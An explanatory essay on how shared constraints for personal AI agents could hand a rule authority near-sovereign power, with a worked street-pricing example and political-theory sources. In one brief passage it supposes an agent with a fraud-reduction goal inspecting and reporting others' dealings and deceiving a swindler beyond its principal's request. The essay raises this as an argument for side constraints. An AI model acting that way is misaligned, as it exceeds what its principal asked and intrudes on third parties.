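# How shared rules for personal AI agents can become a central authority

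## Personal AI agents and the rules they would share

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person by buying, booking, negotiating or filling in applications, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. That person is the agent's principal, a term from law and economics for anyone who hands a task to a representative. Several proposals for a good future with advanced AI would give everyone an agent far more capable than today's and hold all the agents to a few common rules, such as a ban on fraud. These rules are called shared constraints, and every agent must obey them whatever its principal wants. Together they form a rulebook. The worry is that whoever can change, interpret or enforce the rulebook would hold something close to sovereign power, even if the rules began few and modest. The arrangement nonetheless looks decentralised, because each person directs their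 own agent.

### A bargain over diesel fumes

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, describes such a future in some detail in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he published in a personal capacity in autumn 2025. Its title refers to the economist Ronald Coase. When one person's action harms someone else, as smoke from a factory does, economists call the harm an externality. Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, the polluter and the neighbour could strike a private deal that suited both of them better than a total ban or no limit at all. But people have to find one another, state their terms, agree and enforce the agreement, and these transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth. Governments then step in with general rules, which Krier regards as clumsy and easy for special interests to bend. Agents that could find, negotiate and check a deal in a moment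 might remove most of the transaction costs.

In Krier's example, a delivery truck could drive down a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for driving a diesel vehicle there, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour when planning the route. Suppose the detour would cost £3 in fuel and time. If the fees on the street total £2, the truck drives through and pays the family and its neighbours a "clean air fee". If they total £4, it takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to get to the hospital quickly, the agents along the street drop the price to zero or below. The agents can therefore treat an urgent trip differently from a trivial one without an official deciding, which a blanket ban on diesel would not do.

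The bargain still depends on rules that the agents do not make. The delivery company must pay if the family starts with a right to clean air, but the family must pay to keep the truck out if the company starts with a right of way. Krier calls this starting allocation a constitutional choice because it decides who ends up richer, and wealth affects what people can bid. The essay leaves the choice to existing law and democratic politics. Automated escrow, in which a neutral system holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to, would deal with many cases where a company refuses to pay, but Krier keeps a court with the power to compel payment for when escrow fails. The state would therefore still have a role, though a smaller one than it has now.

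### Law, provider and user

Krier compares the rules on each agent to nested Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, which the state enforces. However personalised it is, an agent may not help with fraud, an attack on a hospital's computers, a contract killing or the purchase of materials for a biological weapon. The next doll is the terms of the provider, the company that offers the agent. A provider may bar its agent from certain topics, and Krier counts on competition to discipline providers whose terms are too strict. At the centre is the user, who has wide freedom within these limits to shape the agent to their own preferences and values.

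On the street with the asthmatic child, the law would determine who owes whom and prohibit false claims of illness. The provider's terms might limit what health information the agent may disclose, and the parents would set the price. A parent who dislikes the provider's terms can look for another provider, but can't choose different laws without moving to another country. Shared constraints therefore belong in the law, the outermost layer of Krier's design, though a provider's rule would have the same effect if every provider adopted it.

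Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, proposed a similar arrangement in August 2026 out of concern about the balance of power. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg signed, includes a thought experiment about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Zuckerberg wants agents to share their principal's goals, not the company's, and would restrict people's use of them only "when truly required". The essay still accepts "important legal and safety boundaries" but says little about who would draw them. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing its models, and Zuckerberg thinks an industry-wide version of that process would help.

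### Why agents need common limits

An agent can serve its user faithfully and still do harm, because much of what it does affects other people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for payment, which its user can put towards a later request. But early studies it cites suggest that when assistants of unequal ability negotiate, the abler one gets the better deal for its user, so a person with a weak agent could lose a little in every transaction.

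Another danger is that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a human supervisor to step in. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that guardrails have to be in place beforehand. Automated trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe fall in the stock market, and a similar failure among personal agents could harm people who had no part in their dealings. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe problems for the market as a whole. Agents make searching and contracting cheaper, but they also bring congestion and can obscure prices. The economists say that whether the gains outweigh these problems is an empirical question.

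Not all of these problems call for prohibition. Krier would address inequality between agents with vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power, so that poorer people could afford good ones. Fraud is harder to address with subsidies, because a ban on it works only if it covers everyone. A principal who profits from fraud has no reason to forbid their own agent from committing it, and an honest principal's agent is at a disadvantage against agents under no such ban.

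Bargaining does not work for catastrophic acts. Krier concedes that someone who intends to release a pathogen is not a market participant, and that the agents can do little to stop such a person. A deal needs a price that the injured party would accept and the injurer could pay, and no such price exists for a man-made pandemic. The essay therefore has the state set absolute limits on what agents may do, as well as enforce their contracts.

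### Rules as side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick called rules of this form side constraints. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treats people's rights as limits on how one may act, rather than as goals to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains the difference with a case in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B. If A's duty were to minimize the number of killings, A ought to kill B, but a side constraint forbids A to kill B even to prevent the other three killings. Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives, so a benefit to X, Y and Z does not compensate B for B's loss.

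A side constraint against fraud forbids a personal agent from committing fraud but leaves its goals to its principal. A goal of reducing fraud would give the agent grounds to inspect other people's dealings, report them, and perhaps deceive a swindler, even if its principal had asked only for a cheap flight. Anyone who wants the rulebook to stay small therefore has reason to insist on side constraints.

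People can break a moral constraint, even though they shouldn't. With built-in enforcement, a developer tries to make the forbidden act impossible for a software agent, instead of leaving someone to punish it afterwards.

Nozick also considered which harms a payment can settle. One chapter of the book lets people cross another person's moral boundary without consent if they pay due compensation. They need consent where compensation is impossible or very difficult, as it is for killing. Compensation would be enough for diesel fumes but not for a pathogen, which is roughly how Krier treats them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, compensation can make good a loss without undoing the wrong of using someone, and later in the book Nozick returns to a stricter view on which payment is not enough. He also allowed that constraints might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral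 horror". If agents shared a rulebook, someone would need to decide which harms payment cannot settle and whether any emergency excuses a breach.

### Personal agents in late 2026

Personal agents are already consumer products. According to Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have each released one since the middle of 2026. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), counted three launches in September. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, at first only for adults in the United States. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. At the end of the month, Manus launched Cue, which gives each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet, and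 OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that work through the apps a user connects.

Each developer writes its own rules for these products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's rules for when an agent may act, a way for users to add their own rules, and a separate check before the agent does anything. This arrangement includes both of Krier's inner layers. The provider sets the limits, and the user chooses what the agent may do unprompted within them, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells customers.

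Developers also publish longer documents on how the underlying models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the latest revision similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude. The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that the constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then the user's. Abiri objects that publishing such a document does not make its writers answerable to the people it governs.

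A 2023 experiment gives the objection some weight. Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, and the result overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. The sample was American and the company's text at the time was a short list of principles, so the figure is weak evidence about the 2026 constitution. But it does suggest that different writers would have produced noticeably different rules. One company's rules also don't always cover all its models. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

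No universal rulebook exists. The closest step towards one is OpenAI's proposal of 29 November 2026 for common rules among AI laboratories, summarised in the news briefing *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026). Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before they moved past agreed levels of ability. The proposal concerns how companies develop powerful models, and has little to do with what a personal agent may do for its principal day to day. But the briefing notes that the proposal leaves open who would do the verifying, a question that any rulebook for agents would also have to answer.

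### The argument in five steps

Suppose that a universal rulebook did come into being. The argument that it would create a central authority runs as follows.

1. Every personal AI agent must obey the shared constraints, whatever its principal wants.
2. Some person or body can change, interpret, enforce or suspend those constraints. This is the rule authority.
3. Removing options can direct choices. The constraints leave each agent a permitted set, meaning the actions still open to it once the rules have removed the rest, and whoever can shrink that set far enough can settle what the agent does without ever giving it an order.
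4. Steady pressures widen the rules beyond the harm that first justified them, which is scope growth. They also attract organised groups who want to bend the rules towards their own interests, which is regulatory capture.
5. Nobody can leave. People lack exit, the practical ability to move to an agent or a system under different rules.

The rule authority therefore holds central authority over what people can do through their agents, although no one set out to create it.

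The example of the truck and the asthmatic child shows how this might happen. Suppose the rulebook bans only fraud. Some years later, the rule authority decides that posting a clean air price without medical proof is a misleading claim, and that misleading claims count as fraud. From then on, no family's agent can post the price without medical proof on any street, even though no legislature has voted on street pricing and the wording of the fraud ban hasn't changed.

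Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* contains a precedent for an unplanned authority, in the part subtitled "How to Back into a State without Really Trying". Private protection agencies compete for clients and, to avoid fighting over disputes, agree on courts of appeal and rules of jurisdiction. Nozick describes the outcome as one unified judicial system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this step because the agreement leaves different agencies in operation. The same doubt applies to AI agents. Providers who share some rules do not yet have a ruler, and every step of the argument is needed to explain how they would come to have one.

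The conclusion follows if all five steps hold, but a critic can deny any of them. Step 1 fails if capable agents run outside the rulebook, for instance on a model that someone operates at home. Step 2 is hard to deny outright, because even a rule that nobody can amend needs someone to decide whether a new practice counts as fraud, but several bodies might divide that job so that none holds it alone. Step 4 is a prediction about institutions and could be wrong, in which case the power would still exist but might go unused. Step 5 depends on how many rulebooks there are and how hard it is for a person to switch.

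Krier accepts a version of the danger, agreeing with the economist Daron Acemoglu that people with political power cannot credibly promise to respect others' rights in the future, because no outside enforcer can hold them to it. Krier proposes two remedies, public records of what agents negotiate and automated auditing of officials. Both would make abuse easier to detect, but detection helps only if someone other than the abuser can act on it.

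Step 3 is the step a newcomer is most likely to doubt. A ban on fraud doesn't restrict what people buy or which way they drive, and a person whose agent may do anything except defraud, poison or sabotage seems about as free as before.

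## How a power to forbid becomes a power to direct

Some prohibitions burden people far more than a ban on fraud does. The burden depends on which actions a rule removes and which it leaves available, and a small model makes this precise.

Give every action that a personal agent could take a number u, for how much the principal values the result. The shared constraints rule out some actions, and the rest make up the permitted set P. The agent picks the action in P with the highest u. No rule tells the agent what to choose inside P, and no rule changes what the principal wants. If several bodies make rules, each allows its own set of actions, and the agent may take only those that all of them allow. In mathematical terms, P is the intersection of their sets:

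P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

In Krier's nested dolls, P₁ would be the actions the law allows and P₂ those the provider allows. Adding a rule-maker can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, so a permissive provider cannot restore actions the law forbids.

### Five options and a rising threshold

Take the street with the asthmatic child again. Suppose the rule authority wants delivery traffic to keep moving, and so prefers low and uniform charges for dirty air. It ranks the family's options by a score of its own, v. The family's agent has five options, with invented numbers:

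| What the family's agent could do | Value to the family (u) | Value to the rule authority (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Post the family's own price for diesel vehicles | 10 | 1 |
| Post a price backed by a doctor's letter | 9 | 3 |
| Join a single price for the whole street | 7 | 5 |
| Charge an official standard fee | 4 | 8 |
| Charge nothing and ask drivers to avoid the street | 2 | 9 |

Without any rules, the agent posts the family's own price, which is worth 10. Suppose the authority forbids every action whose v falls below some threshold t. A threshold of 2 removes only the private price, so the agent uses the doctor's letter, worth 9. A threshold of 4 removes the letter too, and the agent joins the street price, worth 7. At 6 it charges the official fee, worth 4, and at 9 it can only ask drivers politely, which is worth 2. As the threshold rises, the authority's score climbs from 1 to 3, 5,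 8 and 9. The authority only forbade actions, and nobody told the family to charge the official fee or to stop charging. The authority could also give a respectable reason for each ban: an unproven illness might be a false claim, doctors' letters are easy to forge, neighbours who agree on a price resemble a cartel, and any fee delays deliveries.

Whatever the numbers, when the authority raises t, v can rise or stay the same but can't fall, as long as some action remains allowed. If the agent's current choice meets the new threshold, it is still the best action available and nothing changes. If it doesn't, the agent must replace it with an action that scores at least the new threshold, which is more than the old choice scored.

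The number of rules, or of remaining options, is therefore a poor guide to how free someone is. To get the action it wants, the authority only has to ban the actions the family likes better. Two bans move the family to the street price. Three permitted actions remain, but anyone who knows the family's preferences can predict which one its agent will take.

Separate rule-makers can also produce a result that none of them chose. Suppose the law forbids only the private price, and the provider forbids only the doctor's letter, to protect health records. The family would get 9 under the law alone and 10 under the provider's rule alone, but it gets 7 under both. But a provider with its own power to forbid can also obstruct the authority. If it barred agents from charging the official fee or making requests of drivers, the authority couldn't push the family past the street price without leaving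 the agent nothing to do.

### The same method in engineering

Engineers use this procedure on purpose when goals conflict, as when a part should be both light and stiff. In multi-objective optimisation, the epsilon-constraint method optimises one goal and turns each of the others into a limit. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits the method to Haimes and colleagues in 1971 and states it as minimising f_m(x) subject to f_k(x) ≤ ε_k for every other goal k. The limits are upper ones because those goals are costs. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) sets lower limits on goals that should be high. The street example takes this second form, maximising u subject to v ≥ t.

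An engineer who moves the limits step by step can trace the whole Pareto front, the set of designs in which no goal can improve unless another gets worse. The family's five options all lie on such a front. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) states that "preferences can be imposed by setting limits on the objectives." In engineering, the person who sets the limits usually cares about all the goals, but with personal agents, the principal supplies the goal that the agent maximises and someone else sets the limit.

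A threshold can't steer the agent to just any option. The engineering paper *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that solutions found with a threshold are always at least weakly efficient, meaning that no available alternative is better on every goal. If the family had a sixth option with u = 6 and v = 4, no threshold would lead the agent to it, because the street price is better for both sides. A threshold of 1 would change nothing because every option already meets it, and a threshold of 10 would leave no solution because no option meets it.

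For an agent, "no solution" means doing nothing, which is itself a choice with a value. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) treats this choice as central to personal agents, since an always-present assistant has to decide whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately refrain before it decides how to act. An agent can obey any side constraint by doing nothing, so inaction belongs in the permitted set. Suppose a good air filter makes the fumes tolerable enough that inaction is worth 5 to the family. At a threshold of 6, the family's agent will choose inaction over the official fee, which is worth only 4. A threshold can push people down to the value of inaction but no further, so the authority can extract more when inaction is worse for them.

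### Take it or leave it

Political economists have studied this dependence since the 1970s. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), a committee or public agency has the sole right to propose a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback already set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The proposer, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda-setter, wants to spend as much as possible, so it asks for the largest sum that a majority prefers to the fallback.

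A voter whose ideal budget is 5, and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept anything up to 10 if the fallback is 0, because 0 and 10 are equally far from 5. If the fallback is 4, the voter will accept at most 6, and if it is 5, the setter can get nothing extra. The outcome ranges from 5 to 10 even though the voter's preferences don't change. If proposals competed openly, the voter in the middle of the range of opinion would usually get their ideal budget.

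Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the model with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the larger the replacement voters will approve, although the best size for the replacement doesn't depend on the old bridge's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that every one of them would like to be smaller. Romer and Rosenthal also propose a test in Oregon, where school boards could spend up to a legal base without a vote. The base grew by 6 per cent a year from what each district had spent in 1916. In districts that spent little that year, the fallback if voters rejected a larger budget was now near zero, so the model predicts that these districts would spend more today. This prediction, which had not yet been tested, contradicts the intuition that a low legal limit keeps spending down.

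A rule authority could be in the setter's position. Suppose other agents will deal with yours only if it accepts the rulebook, and that your ideal strictness on the same scale is 5, enough to stop fraud. While agents handle only a few bookings, refusing does you little harm, because you can still book by phone. Once landlords, shops and employers deal only through agents, refusing leaves you worse off than if there were no common rules at all. If exclusion is as bad for you as being eight points from your ideal, you will accept a rulebook of strictness 13. Your consent would be genuine, but it would be weak evidence that the rules suited you.

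The rule authority might be even stronger than Romer and Rosenthal's setter, who does not control the fallback. If the authority also decided who may connect to the network, it could make exclusion worse, and people would then accept a wider range of rules. Romer and Rosenthal noticed a related danger in "sunset legislation", under which a programme ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. If nobody is willing to let the programme lapse, the threat of a lapse strengthens the agency that writes the renewal. A sunset clause on a rule people are unwilling to lose, such as a ban on fraud, could strengthen the rule authority in the same way.

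Romer and Rosenthal's model measures how much room a setter has, and a setter won't necessarily use all of it. They conclude that a setter with an ideal of its own proposes that ideal whenever voters would accept more. An authority that wanted only a fraud ban would stop there.

Repeated votes can widen that room if one party, the agenda setter, makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the last result, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. In their example, the setter likes policy w best, then x, then y, then z, and the law starts at z. A majority prefers y to z, another majority prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x. With three rounds, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each passes. Voters accept y in the first round because they know that rejecting it would lead to x in the end, while accepting it leads to w, which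 most of them prefer to x. Yet in the three-voter version, all three prefer the original z to the final w.

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which means that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions, and usually fails with one or two. A vote only on how strict a fraud ban should be is therefore fairly safe, but adding privacy, prices and access to the same vote makes it much less safe. The result also requires a fixed end to the voting, since earlier research found that open-ended negotiation severely constrains the setter.

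### Where prohibitions fail to steer

In the street example, the family's ranking is exactly the reverse of the authority's, so any ban that affects the family moves it in the authority's direction, even a ban with an honest purpose. Interests are seldom so opposed. Suppose an agent's best action has u = 10 and v = 6, and its next best has u = 9 and v = 2. A ban on the best action then lowers the authority's score from 6 to 2. When the two rankings are unrelated, bans that ignore v will push people away from the authority's favourite about as often as towards it, so they restrict people without steering them. A fraud ban is like this as long as "fraud" keeps its ordinary meaning. It starts to steer people when someone defines fraud with v in mind, which is one reason some writers trust general rules.

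The same bans affect people differently. The neighbours may have preferred the official fee from the start because they hate haggling, so the bans that moved the first family three places down its list don't affect them. Directing one person whose tastes are known takes only a few well-chosen bans, but directing millions of people to the same action would mean forbidding nearly everything else. If many good actions are still permitted, people have real choice. A ban on an action worth 10 also hardly matters if an agent finds an unregulated one worth 9.9.

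The authority's ignorance gives people only limited protection. To apply a threshold, the authority must know how each action scores on v, but it doesn't need to know u. Whatever the family wants, its agent will choose something that scores at least t, or do nothing. But an authority that doesn't know u can't tell how high it can set t before people stop using their agents. It also can't score actions nobody has thought of yet, and capable agents will invent many. For these, it has to rely on rough categories such as "misleading claim", which will catch some harmless actions and miss some it would want to stop.

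*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov 2024) examines how much an agenda-setter loses by not knowing a voter's preferences. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the voter's ideal is either 5 or 2, so the most the voter would accept is either 10 or 4. A setter who knew the ideal was 5 could get 10, but one who doesn't know has to start high and lower the offer after a refusal. A voter whose ideal is 5 expects the later offer of 4 and, if waiting makes almost no difference to them, will accept no more than 6, which is as far from 5 as 4 is. Keeping their preferences private therefore reduces what the setter can get from this voter from 10 to 6.

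That protection may not hold when a group decides. Evdokimov finds that when at least two voters must approve and all are equally well informed, the setter can still get the full 10 in the outcome that suits it best. So a person deciding alone whether to accept a rulebook may be better able to hold out than a committee deciding for everyone.

### Whether this power is sovereignty

Sovereignty, in the usual legal sense, is the highest power in a political order and derives from no other, so a power to steer is not yet sovereignty. Thomas Hobbes came close to the idea of a permitted set in *Leviathan* (1651). He defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles, and wrote that water held in by banks runs downhill freely but must follow the channel. In a later chapter, he compared laws to hedges, which are there "not to stop travellers, but to keep them in the way". He said the purpose of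 law was to direct people, though he meant away from harm, and he thought unnecessary laws were bad.

In the chapter *Of Civil Laws* (Standard Ebooks), Hobbes also explains how to recognise a sovereign. He argues that whoever can repeal the laws is not bound by them, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". The lawmaker is whoever keeps the laws in force now, regardless of who first wrote them. He adds that anyone who can twist a law's meaning by interpreting it replaces the sovereign as lawmaker.

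By these tests, a rule authority is sovereign over personal agents only if nobody above it can reverse its decisions. In Krier's design a legislature could reverse them, so the authority would be subordinate. Its position would be less clear after the ruling that treated an unproven air price as fraud. The authority would have made new law without changing the written rules, and it would remain the real lawmaker until a court or legislature overruled it.

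Hobbes thought the power to make rules had a natural limit, because no state has or could have enough rules to regulate everything people do and say. That leaves subjects free to buy and sell, make contracts, and choose their home, diet and trade. People would hand most of these decisions to a personal agent, so a rulebook for agents could reach the area that Hobbes thought laws would leave alone. He also called laws "artificial chains" that hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult, but enforcement built into agents would make their rules difficult to break.

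The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system rests on a rule of recognition, which officials use to decide what counts as law. He rejected the idea that law is a sovereign's command, because no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats yields the idea of a rule (Hart 1961, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*). In England, officials recognise as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts (*The Foundations of a Legal System*). Gardner explains in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that nobody legislates this rule, and that officials, mainly judges, make it gradually through their decisions while believing that they are only applying it.

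If Hart is right, a rule authority has power only because other people treat its decisions as valid. The companies that run the agents and the courts that hear disputes could stop doing so. The authority is therefore less absolute than Hobbes's sovereign, but it can direct agents just as well while the acceptance lasts. The acceptance might also come from very few people. If agents installed any rule that carried the authority's digital signature, the engineers who maintain the signature check would play the role of Hart's officials, and what the principals thought would make no difference.

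In *Political Theology* (1922), the German jurist Carl Schmitt tied sovereignty to emergencies: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception" (George Schwab's translation). Schmitt argued that general rules presuppose normal conditions, and that nobody can list every emergency in advance or say what each will require. A constitution can therefore at most name the person who will act. He defined sovereignty as a monopoly on the final decision rather than on force. During a large cyberattack, for example, a rule authority might lift the ban on deception so that agents could mislead the attackers, or freeze every payment that agents make. It would then decide both when the ordinary rules apply and what replaces them.

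A company may hold some of this power. Dias Ferreira distinguishes the principal's right to withdraw an agent's authority from the practical ability to shut the agent down, which a vendor may hold instead. A vendor with that ability can leave the agent with no permitted actions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* sets out objections to Schmitt's conclusion. The law can itself assign the authority to interpret and apply each rule, and making the final decision doesn't make someone sovereign. Many democracies also plainly have legal systems, even though nobody in them seems able to suspend the law altogether. Germany's 1919 constitution divided this power by letting the president declare an emergency and parliament demand that it end. Schmitt replied that such controls make sovereignty matter less but don't abolish it.

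Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents. Scholars disagree about how far his theory led him to do so. One can use his test to find out who holds emergency power over a rulebook without agreeing that anyone should hold it alone.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. In the street example, suppose that t is 0 and the family's agent posts its own price, worth the full 10. If the authority could raise t to 9 tomorrow without answering to anyone, the family is already dominated on Pettit's account.

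Hobbes would have called the same family free. The city of Lucca had the word LIBERTAS written on its turrets, but Hobbes denied that its citizens had any more liberty than a subject in Constantinople. He held that people are free to do whatever the law does not forbid, whoever makes the law. A critic of the rulebook needs more of the five-step argument if Hobbes is right than if Pettit is. On Hobbes's view, a power that nobody uses takes no freedom away, so the critic must also show that the rules will widen. On Pettit's view, the power itself is the harm, so the objection holds even if the rules never widen.

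One practical reason to agree at least partly with Pettit is that people adapt to powers they know about. A family that knows the authority dislikes private air prices may settle for the street price to avoid a ban. The authority's ranking has then changed the outcome before the authority has forbidden anything.

Any body strong enough to stop fraud could do worse, but Pettit argues that even an effective government does not dominate citizens who share control over it on equal terms. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, raise the same concern about governing AI systems whose operators nobody can identify or compel. They propose "architectural constraint", which means shaping the technical environment so that only certain actions are possible. They warn that this kind of control can turn into unaccountable rule by technicians, and they require it to meet the conditions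 of non-domination, legitimacy, transparency and the possibility of challenge. They see the central political problem as giving the public democratic control over the design choices that determine what the systems can do.

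## Why built-in rules bind harder than laws

Control over design choices matters because people lose most of their ways of resisting a rule once it is built into the software. For example, the family's agent may no longer post a clean air price without medical proof. Under an ordinary law, a parent who disagreed with this ban could post the price anyway, pay the fine and appeal, and a judge might agree that an honest parent's word isn't fraud. With built-in enforcement, the agent never posts the price, so there is no fine to appeal and no judge considers the question.

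### Rules that don't depend on obedience

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the comparison between law and software famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He identified four things that regulate behaviour. Law works through the threat of punishment, social norms through disapproval, markets through prices, and architecture through the way the physical or digital world is built. The layout of a road, for example, can slow drivers more reliably than a sign. On a computer network the architecture is code, so the people who write the code regulate everyone who uses it, often without the users noticing.

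A law needs someone who can understand it and decide whether to comply, but a crash barrier, as Hu and Rong point out, stops a car whatever the driver knows or intends. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative rules, which govern an activity that would exist anyway, and constitutive rules, which define what counts as a move. A speed limit is regulative, while a draft standard for trade between agents on the Ethereum blockchain is constitutive, because it releases money from escrow only after an evaluator has approved the work. Users can add a check that cancels a deal when a party's reputation score is too low, so a low-scoring agent's trades fail without anyone having to punish it.

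The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of control technological management. Regulators who use it change what people can do, instead of telling them what they ought to do or what would be prudent. One of his worries is that people lose the chance to choose to do right when doing wrong is impossible. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the law professor Michael Rich considers cars with sensors that would keep a drunk driver off the road. Such cars could prevent deaths, whereas punishing a driver afterwards does nothing for the people killed. But they would also stop someone slightly over the limit from driving a dying passenger to hospital, even though a court might well have excused that driver.

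Rules built into today's AI agents are less dependable than a physical barrier. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training frequently fails even in leading models. A check outside the model, such as a payment network that rejects forbidden transfers, is harder to get around. Unreliable rules would leave some room for resistance, but mainly for people with the skill to find the weaknesses, who are not necessarily those with the best reasons to disobey.

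### What people can do with a law they can break

Connecticut once made it a crime to use contraceptives. In 1961 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the law, largely because the state almost never enforced it. Later that year Estelle Griswold and a doctor, C. Lee Buxton, opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. A court convicted them and fined each of them $100. They appealed, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck the law down. The Court decided the question only after someone had broken the law. If the clinic had bought its supplies through an agent that could not order contraceptives, there would have been no conviction to appeal. Some courts do review laws that nobody has broken yet, and a rulebook for agents could include a similar procedure, but someone would have to set it up.

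Civil disobedience also requires people to break a rule in public. Rosa Parks's arrest for refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery in 1955 set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. If passengers' agents could reserve only the permitted seats, passengers could still organise a boycott, but there would be no arrest to make the injustice visible. They could also act without their agents if the bus company still dealt directly with people.

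Juries can soften a law without anyone changing it. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were worth, to save the thief's life. A program that compared the market price with 40 shillings would not have allowed this. Laws can also lose force through neglect, as Connecticut's nearly had, but a built-in rule applies in full until someone removes it.

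Police and other officials overlook small breaches every day, and legislators write laws expecting them to. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) treats this slack as a safeguard worth protecting. It divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis of guilt, and action against the offender, and proposes that anyone who automates one stage should preserve human judgment and inefficiency in another. Red-light cameras, for instance, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and an official may look at the photographs before a ticket goes out. When a rule is built into an agent, all three stages happen at the moment the agent considers an act. An official has no later chance to show mercy, so any leniency has to be in the rule itself.

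Discretion has done harm as well as good. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the killers of Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old, and police officers who may choose whom to stop can choose by race. A built-in rule at least applies to everyone whose agent carries it. Making an act impossible also does little harm when nearly everyone accepts the ban and a single breach would be irreparable. Nobody needs a test case to decide whether people may release a pathogen, for example. Building in a rule does much more harm when people dispute its meaning, as with a ban on "misleading claims".

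### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Before a machine can enforce a rule, someone has to translate it into a form the machine can use. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much depends on the translator. They used a sensor to record a car's speed during an hour-long commute, then asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software to compare the readings with the speed limit and issue mock tickets.

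Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that programmers applying the letter of the law had to ticket every violation, while those applying its intent had to tolerate minor ones. Another group received a written specification that had already gone through legal review. All the programmers had two weeks, according to *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

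*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, reports that for the same drive, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every reading above the limit. The law didn't specify whether a stretch of speeding was one offence or many, so if a sensor takes a reading every second, a minute of speeding could be one offence or sixty. It also didn't specify how far or for how long a driver must exceed the limit before it matters. Even with the cruise control set exactly at the limit, hills pushed the car above it. A reviewed specification reduced the disagreement between programmers but didn't eliminate it.

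Some of the spread was deliberate, because the researchers had given the programmers different instructions. The programmers also had no legal training, and lawyers would probably have agreed with one another more often. But lawyers would have faced the same gaps in the law, and how they filled them would have determined who got a ticket. The experiment also concerned punishment, not prevention. A car that couldn't exceed the limit would remove the counting problem, though its designers would still have to decide how to handle hills, faulty sensors and medical emergencies.

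A speed limit is about as exact as a law can be. "Misleading" has no unit of measurement, so whoever translated a fraud ban for personal agents would have far more to decide. Each decision would change what the agents were allowed to do, while the published rule stayed the same. People might also find it hard to learn what the translator had decided. According to *AI and Microdirectives*, American defendants accused of drink-driving struggle to obtain the source code of the breathalyzers used against them, even though courts have found serious flaws in some of these devices. Manufacturers and courts often refuse, and the few orders to disclose the code have usually followed years of expensive litigation.

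### One update for every agent

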